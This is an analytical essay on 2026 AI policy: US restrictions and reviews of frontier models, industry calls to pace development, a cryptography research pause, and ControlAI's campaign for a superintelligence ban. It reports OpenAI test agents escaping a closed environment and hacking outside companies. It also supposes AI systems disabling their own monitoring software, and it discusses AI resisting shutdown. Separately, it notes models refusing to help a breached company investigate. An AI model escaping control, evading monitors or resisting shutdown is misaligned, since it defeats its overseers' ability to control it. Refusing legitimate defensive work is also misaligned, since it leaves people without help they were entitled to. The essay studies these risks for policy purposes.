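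A single letter took two leading models offline worldwide in an afternoon, which offers some encouragement to campaigners who doubt that the state could stop an AI company. But the order restricted access by foreigners, while these campaigners fear a system that might escape human control, which would be no less dangerous if all its users were American. Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users. Anthropic also kept the models and could keep developing their successors. An order like this could even make development less safe, because it would keep foreign safety researchers from the models they were supposed to test.

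The White House next asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and on June 26 the company limited the model to vetted partners and planned to release it in stages. Officials had decided that its capabilities were similar to those that led to the order against Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

These interventions came sooner than many experts had expected. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert in the survey, which closed on June 10, gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The order of June 12 did not qualify as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. The delay of GPT-5.6, 16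 days after the survey closed, came closer to qualifying, although OpenAI agreed to it.

### A review that companies could decline

Meanwhile, the administration had been working on a more regular process for examining new models. Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. On June 2 he signed a weaker version in private.

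The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a review in three stages:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems.
2. The NSA's director uses the tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

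The order says its section on this review does not authorize a licensing requirement, so a company can refuse to take part and release its model anyway. The order names adversaries, thieves and criminals as threats but does not mention an AI that escapes its developers' control. The tests might still help detect that danger, because an escaping AI would need many of the skills they measure, such as breaking into other computers.

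Three days later Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also requires these systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Officials were therefore aware that AI could be hard to control, but they treated controllability as a requirement for systems they intended to use. Together, the two documents gave the agencies an early look at new models and instructions to use more of them.

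The administration announced on August 3 that it had completed the review framework but did not disclose what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes, and they discussed the result privately with officials the next day.

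This secrecy makes an international agreement harder to build. Other governments cannot copy a standard they have never seen, or check whether American companies meet it. The government has good reason to classify the tests themselves, because a detailed list of what a model must do to count as dangerous would help attackers, but that does not explain why it would also hide the timetable or the appeals procedure.

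The review may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". If the report is right, officials have more power over AI companies than the published rules give them. But VandeHei does not say what was wrong with the models, so readers cannot tell whether the agency feared hackers, China or the models themselves.

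### The fear of helping China

David Sacks publicly objected when the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. He wrote that Trump had declared a year earlier that America was in a global AI race and would win it by favoring innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* strengthens his objection by reporting that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems already matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If that is right, limiting only American models would do little to keep these skills from attackers, and American companies would lose customers.

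Sacks concluded from this argument that the United States should stop restricting its own companies. It is a good argument against restricting one country's companies, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that binds both the United States and China. Someone who accepted the argument could just as well conclude that the United States should negotiate such an agreement.

The five senators, all from the opposing party, also argued from the AI race with China. They wanted Congress to write clear rules so that buyers would not turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June 12 order. But the researcher Sam Bresnick told Gioino that companies adopt Chinese models mainly because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. He agreed that unpredictable American policy made the problem worse. Some in China also talked of keeping the country's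 own most advanced models from foreigners.

The officials who imposed the restrictions also believed that the United States had to win the AI race. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the ultimate threat from AI was somebody accidentally producing something ten times worse than Covid, and also that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Officials in both camps wanted the United States to have the most powerful AI but disagreed about whether limits on its use would help. Security concerns outweighed the desire to win for 18 days in the case of Fable 5 and somewhat longer for GPT-5.6, but a halt would require them to do so for years.

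### What people blame after an accident

Some people hope that stronger limits on AI will follow a warning shot, an accident that frightens governments without being large enough to destroy them. Outside the campaign, some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected smaller disasters to bring protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

A warning shot helps only if people blame the AI, as Futerman noted, because the remedy they choose depends on what they think went wrong. People who blame criminals will want to limit who can use the models, those who blame careless engineers will want stricter testing and perhaps damages, and those who blame a rival country will want to get ahead of it. Even people who blame the AI may think the developer can fix the fault in the next version. They have a reason to stop development only if they also believe that nobody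 knows how to build a more capable system without the same fault.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into outside companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No criminal or foreign government had directed them, so the episode is a good test of Futerman's argument.

Many people blamed the AI. Five senators wrote that the models had acted "without any instructions to take those actions". In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official, says that OpenAI effectively lost control of its technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios, and it shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved. The company's brief pause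 went further than any known federal response.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had built AI without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court can order a company to pay for such a failure or to be more careful, but a lawsuit about one company's precautions is unlikely to stop the whole industry.

The senators also used the accident, in which American AI escaped from an American company, to argue for keeping American AI competitive. American models had refused to help the hacked company investigate, so it had to use a Chinese model. The senators cited this as a sign that overcautious American products could drive customers abroad.

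The government's unpublished review framework arrived two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the break-in cannot explain it because the June order had already set a deadline of August 1. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) mentions a bipartisan bill in Congress that raised the possibility of the government intervening to shut down dangerous AI systems. The power to shut down a particular system after it misbehaves would be a useful part of the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher describe, but companies could keep building new systems until officials used it.

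### AI companies ask for a way to slow down

The strongest reaction came from employees of the leading AI companies. On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They named the AI itself as the danger and were especially worried about systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

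The request for tools to "deliberately pace" AI came from this statement, whose signers wanted the tools developed internationally. According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later rather than a pause, with a neutral party to confirm that everyone else was slowing down too.

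The July incidents probably brought the statement more signatures and attention, but the concern behind it predated them. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, after disclosing that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. Altman said he had raised the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the statement.

For campaigners, the request is closer to MIRI's preparations than to its halt. Tools that can prove a company has slowed down could also prove that it has stopped. But many signers expect to keep building. Martin explains that the industry prefers "pace" to "pause" because people in it tend to believe that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible, so they hope only to slow it enough for safeguards to catch up. MIRI would answer that a slower race still ends in superintelligence if alignment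 takes decades.

Calls for a slowdown grew in September. In a September 4 letter on a New York State Assembly (2026) page, the signers urged the AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it. They thought AI was advancing too fast to wait for laws or treaties, though they did not regard the framework as a substitute for them. A week later Amodei published an essay calling on the companies to slow down, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed.

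Martin traces this change of opinion to several causes, including the July break-in, the growing number of scientists who warned of danger, and a report from Anthropic that people in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons. So even when the industry was most alarmed, people feared human enemies as well as uncontrolled AI.

The companies had a financial reason not to act alone. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the executives spoke. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. The companies might well benefit from rules that kept out new competitors, but a real slowdown would cost them a great deal, so self-interest explains the warnings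 only partly at best.

Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay, although the people who build the most powerful AI had said publicly that it was advancing too fast to be safe. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", though he insisted that he was not downplaying the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Other governments were divided. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, describes mixed reactions from policymakers still struggling to reconcile safety with innovation.

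### An intelligence chief and talks with Beijing

Within weeks Trump gave the security establishment a larger role. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days, until early 2027, to produce a report.

VandeHei thinks Trump almost certainly chose Clayton partly because the director oversees the NSA, which has more of the people and skills to test advanced models than any other federal agency. An intelligence chief can see what the NSA learns about dangerous models and take it directly to the president, which is the kind of influence campaigners hoped security officials would gain. But the force could also reinforce officials' habit of seeing AI as a contest with China.

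The United States and China held talks on AI even as they raced to develop it. Before a summit in Beijing in May, Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping would discuss AI. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

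Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Without a written agreement, neither country has promised anything the other could check. Like the red lines that security professionals endorsed, a rule about military decisions would not stop either country from training a superintelligence.

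The incident channel could be more useful to campaigners. Scher and colleagues had recommended hotlines between Washington and Beijing as a step towards a halt. If an American AI system broke into Chinese computers by accident, the US government would need a quick and credible way to say that it had not ordered an attack. Using the channel for several such accidents might also persuade both governments that they have a common problem. The talks show that a president can call AI a race and still negotiate with his rival about it, though by December they had not limited what either country could build.

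### The pause in cryptography research

The furthest-reaching restriction of 2026 concerned weaknesses in cryptography, not an AI escaping. Cryptography protects bank payments, passwords and private messages with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve. While testing unreleased models, researchers at two companies separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics and reported them to the government, according to a December 5 joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026). The weaknesses do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public.

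VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries reporting by Reuters, says Anthropic has held back such work since October and Google halted its own in November. OpenAI also paused. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied.

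Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

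The NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant result first. It has shown its proposals to the companies, but it is unclear whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Unlike the earlier restrictions on access and release, the pause affected what companies could develop. Officials acted before anyone had been harmed, apparently without needing a new law or a visible accident. This counts somewhat against the warning-shot argument. The July break-in, which nobody could blame on a foreign enemy, led to no known federal restriction. But a laboratory discovery led to a halt in research at three of the world's leading AI companies, because it threatened something the NSA already protects and because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.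 The agency could see at once what the danger was and who was responsible for dealing with it.

The pause therefore differs from a halt in kind, not just in scale. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, he decided that the United States itself would not have them. The NSA, by contrast, breaks codes, and the first look it wants would give it whatever the companies discover. A government that treated superintelligence the same way might stop private companies from building it and continue the work in secret.

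Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the effort was bound to fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones.

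If the same gap applies to cryptography, Chinese researchers could know by January what Anthropic knew when it stopped in October. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, so a pause by American companies alone might not last long enough to protect even them. It would still give people some time to switch to the newer standards, as the NSA publicly urged everyone to do on December 2, and switching would protect people in other countries too. A pause on superintelligence would have no such replacement ready, because nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence.

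Altman supported the government's right to decide how companies do this research, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the state has a strong interest in it. He is probably right. Encryption research would also be hard to restrict by treaty. To ask China to stop the same work, American officials would have to indicate which kinds of mathematics worried them. Both countries' spies would also have to give up a source of intelligence. Cooperation among friendly scientists could suffer too. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might see their own discoveries classified and lose the right to read them.

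## How campaigners word the case for a halt

In 2026 the US government acted most readily when officials could picture a hacker or a foreign state exploiting AI. Campaigners for a halt want officials to act on a danger that could arise without a human enemy, and their wording may affect whether officials think of halting development or getting ahead of rivals.

Campaigners can say that superintelligence could kill everyone, that it threatens the survival and sovereignty of every state, including the one that builds it, or that it would give terrorists and rivals new weapons. All three claims could be true, but if an official hears only one, the remedy they favor will probably depend on which one it is.

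### One briefing, worded three ways

In a hypothetical case, an analyst has to brief a defense secretary about a company whose AI systems will soon design their own successor. In tests, the systems have already switched off the software that monitors them.

| Message | What the analyst writes after stating the facts | The secretary's likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "Leading scientists warn that AI far more capable than people could kill everyone. Nobody knows how to prevent this." | Do other scientists agree, and whose job is this? |
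| Threat to every state | "If the successor escaped control, no army could stop it, including ours. That is true whichever country builds it." | Would China stop too, and how would we know? |
| New weapons | "Terrorists could use the successor to design a virus. A hostile state could use it to shut down our power grid." | Keep it from our enemies and get it for our own forces. |

These responses are guesses, though officials have reacted in similar ways before. A defense secretary who believes the extinction message has every reason to want nobody to build superintelligence, because no country would win. But the message is easy to doubt, and it gives a defense department nothing obvious to do. When scientists warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s, the Pentagon accepted that it was possible but kept its existing programs.

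Security professionals would probably find the weapons message easiest to accept, since most of those surveyed in 2026 already ranked misuse by adversaries among AI's greatest threats. But that message suggests controlling who gets the technology. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing to be first. The poll described that approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A respondent could choose it and still want American companies to train stronger models in private.

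The message about every state resembles the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* and calls for work the secretary already knows, such as watching rivals and negotiating with them. But an AI that no army could stop sounds like a weapon worth having to anyone who thinks engineers could control it. The analyst therefore does better to write "if the successor escaped control" before mentioning armies, to keep the secretary out of Futerman's "valley of doom".

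Groups that describe superintelligence as a national security threat don't always call for a halt. The CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* warns that superintelligent AI could alter the global balance of power. But it asks policymakers to adopt Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy of deterrence and competition rather than a halt, partly "to ensure U.S. leadership".

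### ControlAI's campaign among legislators

ControlAI combines the extinction and security messages in its *Campaign Statement* for British politicians. The statement opens with a warning from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It credits specialized AI with helping science, growth and public services, then says superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

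ControlAI's staff began asking politicians to sign in late 2024, when they had no contacts in Parliament. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members had held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who had not already backed the campaign then signed.

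Those figures come partly from ControlAI, and lgonza and a co-author declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with it. They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain and found that it had recruited politicians unusually fast. But it has not yet obtained a law, while Friends of the Earth, whose "Big Ask" campaign was one of the eight, obtained a binding climate law within three and a half years.

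Leticia García Martínez, who leads the British briefings, advises showing politicians the 2023 expert statement and letting them read the signers' names, and does this before making any claim that AI could cause extinction (*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 2025). Some politicians are surprised to find the heads of the leading AI companies among the signers. García Martínez explains why experts worry about losing control only after that, starting with how developers train AI. Most of the politicians knew little about AI beyond using a chatbot for simple tasks.

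Before the campaign started, parliamentary staff and some MPs predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and about a third of the first 70 or so politicians signed. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 had signed, because supporters introduced their colleagues and newcomers felt less exposed.

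Support for the British statement is good evidence that politicians will sign a warning about extinction, but weaker evidence that they support a halt, because the statement calls only for regulation. The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes further, saying that protecting Canadians from superintelligence "must be a national security priority" and calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it. It lists 13 supporters from several parties, one of whom signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. ControlAI has used nearly the same text in Germany, where one sentence still called on Canada to negotiate the ban.

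The British campaign has also moved from regulation towards prohibition. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment would also require a report on the causes of such emergencies that considers superintelligence as one of them. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted.

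The bill described in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* is the clearest example of using a security argument to call for a halt. It would ban AI that could seriously damage British security by displacing or subverting human authorities. Developers who broke the ban could go to prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide prohibition. The bill does not have government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without it.

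Success with legislators does not show that security officials would respond the same way. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, but it had only about one recorded meeting with a minister between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while AI companies and their allies had at least 530.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, took the case for prohibition to a wider audience in TIME on September 23, 2026, urging governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). Miotti had set out the reasoning three months earlier in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). There, Miotti begins with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model, then argues that Washington is missing a larger danger. In Miotti's view, superintelligence would pursue its own objectives and could overpower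 any country's security forces, so no government has an interest in building it or in anyone else building it.

To address that danger, Miotti proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and negotiate a verified agreement with other countries. Members of the agreement would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence.

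### The case for speaking plainly

MIRI's leaders think campaigners should say openly that they fear extinction. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction*, Soares gives four objections to talking instead about lost jobs, deepfakes or terrorists with chatbots. Listeners can tell when a speaker's stated reasons aren't the real ones, and they stop trusting the speaker. The tactic is probably unnecessary, because many officials take the extinction argument seriously. It produces policies for the wrong problem. There may also be no time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to extinction.

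The point about policies is the strongest because it does not depend on judging how anyone feels. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder for a terrorist to create a virus, but it would not stop a company from training a superintelligence. A campaigner who won that policy would have used up some of an official's time and goodwill on it.

Soares has less evidence that candor persuades. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner where people worried about AI suggested to an elected official that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry. Soares also cites praise from national security professionals for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both examples are encouraging but selective, since officials who found the argument absurd may have been too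 polite to say so.

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. One of its drafters thought it might have passed if it had been slightly milder. Soares thought its mildness had hurt it, because politicians who heard no clear warning of extinction saw the bill as an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry. He accepts that the veto fits both explanations.

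A plain warning can also help officials believe in the danger without persuading them that the United States and China could both stop racing. After JD Vance, the US vice president, had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Soares was pleased that Vance was considering the real problem, but Vance had understood the warning and still hesitated because of China.

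### When a security argument is a substitute

MIRI's objections apply to arguments that campaigners use in place of their real reasons. One way to spot such an argument is to ask whether the speaker would still want a halt if the problem it describes were solved. For example, bioterrorism is a substitute argument for someone who fears loss of control, because they would still want a halt if companies found a perfect way to stop terrorists from making viruses with AI.

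A campaigner who tells a defense ministry that superintelligence could overpower it is describing the central danger in terms of the ministry's own job. This is a sincere security argument, and it supports a halt just as the warning about extinction does. If no AI could ever overpower a government, most of the case for a halt would disappear along with the security argument.

In 2026, the defense think tank RUSI published *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* by Des Browne, a former British defense secretary who signed ControlAI's statement. Browne writes that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. It would therefore be a threat in its own right, whoever built it. Browne warns of extinction and the loss of national sovereignty, and asks Britain to ban superintelligence at home before building a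 coalition to ban it everywhere.

A campaigner can also honestly mention terrorism to support something short of a halt, such as Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. The argument becomes misleading if the campaigner hides the other purpose of stopping runaway AI projects. García Martínez's rule for politicians of different parties is also useful here: "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." For example, nobody in Beijing could repeat a campaigner's private argument to the Pentagon that a halt would preserve American supremacy.

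### Wording that might prevent a race

Campaigners can distinguish ordinary competition in AI from a race to superintelligence, as Futerman recommends. ControlAI does this in its statements by praising specialized AI or calling many AI systems benign.

The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because the same companies use the same chips for both. Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to displace human authorities. Inspectors might be unable to confirm that ability until someone had built the system, so the bill also restricts the steps that lead there. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses a broader definition. It would ban AI that could overthrow the government, as well as any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The broader definition is easier to test for, but it covers AGI and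 therefore much of what the two countries are competing to build.

Supporters may want both restraint and a larger national AI industry. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, defined success as "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" together with formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*. Britain could spend the money on specialized systems and still support a halt on superintelligence. But a minister might fund the investment, issue the recognition and never introduce the ban. Browne tries to prevent this by arguing that true AI sovereignty means keeping humans in control of AI.

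Campaigners can also name loss of control as the danger every time they mention what superintelligence could do. Sobel told Parliament that it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". This phrase lets officials who are used to foreign enemies picture a similar threat, without naming a country. Emphasizing loss of control will not persuade everyone, since Aschenbrenner took that risk seriously and still favored an American lead.

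Another precaution is to attach a specific proposal to each warning, so that officials don't have to invent a remedy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas became popular in Biden's Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give its first owner lasting dominance. Officials already saw China as a rival, and they concluded from these ideas that the United States had to stop it from getting AGI first. Politicians also want to know what they can do. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

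A specific proposal for a halt may attract less support than a general call for safety. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Campaigners who always ask for a halt will therefore sometimes lose people who would have signed something milder, but if they never ask, they can't know whether the signers would support one.

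Campaigners have done less about making the same case in Beijing than about any other safeguard. ControlAI works in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, so its results don't show how Chinese officials would respond. Some of its arguments would also sound different to them. Miotti notes that Western countries and their partners control the supply of advanced chips, which makes a ban enforceable, but a Chinese official might take this as a new justification for existing export controls.

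A publication from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that talk of an "AI race" makes it hard for politicians to cooperate without seeming to concede an advantage. It says sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and argues for small practical steps, citing Cold War hotlines. Campaigners who followed this advice would start with crisis channels and shared incident reports. They could still say they hoped for a halt, but they would ask for it later than they do in London.

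### What experiments on wording have found

No published experiment appears to have compared extinction, state survival and enemy weapons as reasons to support a halt or an AI treaty. In the closest study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

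Of the six themes, jobs and children did best, and extinction came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. None of the themes was the survival of the state. The method only ranks messages against one another, so it can't measure how much any of them would change support for a policy.

Differences in setting may explain why the result seems to contradict ControlAI's experience with the word "extinction". A person choosing between slogans online has a few seconds, whereas García Martínez's politicians had up to 45 minutes, a list of eminent signers and someone to answer questions. Officials may also differ from the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.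 Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey with the same wording.

In opinion polling from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, support for overseeing AI ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question, and testing models for national security had the least support. The questions described different policies, so the gap hints at the effect of the word "security" but doesn't isolate it.

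*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a 42-person pilot study that came closer to testing a security message. After reading about an AI-driven conflict between nations, participants put the chance of a robust mutual pause by the United States and China at 19%, up from 13%. They were forecasting what governments would do rather than saying what they wanted, and the sample was too small to support firm conclusions.

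GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*|GovAI survey is a better model for a future test. Its researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a nationalist article about AI, one about the risk of an arms race, one about common humanity, or none. But the articles quoted different people, including a security official and Stephen Hawking, so readers might have responded to the speaker as well as the message. The articles also warned of war between countries, not of AI escaping control.

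Research on climate change gives campaigners reason to be cautious about the national security framing. In a 2012 experiment, Teresa Myers and colleagues presented climate change to Americans as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The security version angered some people who already doubted the problem, while the health version tended to make readers more hopeful. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found in 2016 that new justifications for climate policy did little to increase support for it. These studies are only indirect evidence, because a country might hope to dominate the world by building superintelligence, but not by emitting carbon.

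A direct test would give officials one of the three briefings at random and ask them to choose between a halt, tighter controls on users and a government AI project. Including the government project matters because a message could increase support for both a halt and a race. If 30% chose a halt after one briefing and 40% after another, researchers would need about 350 people per briefing to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 security professionals. With that many people split into three groups, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 30 percentage points.
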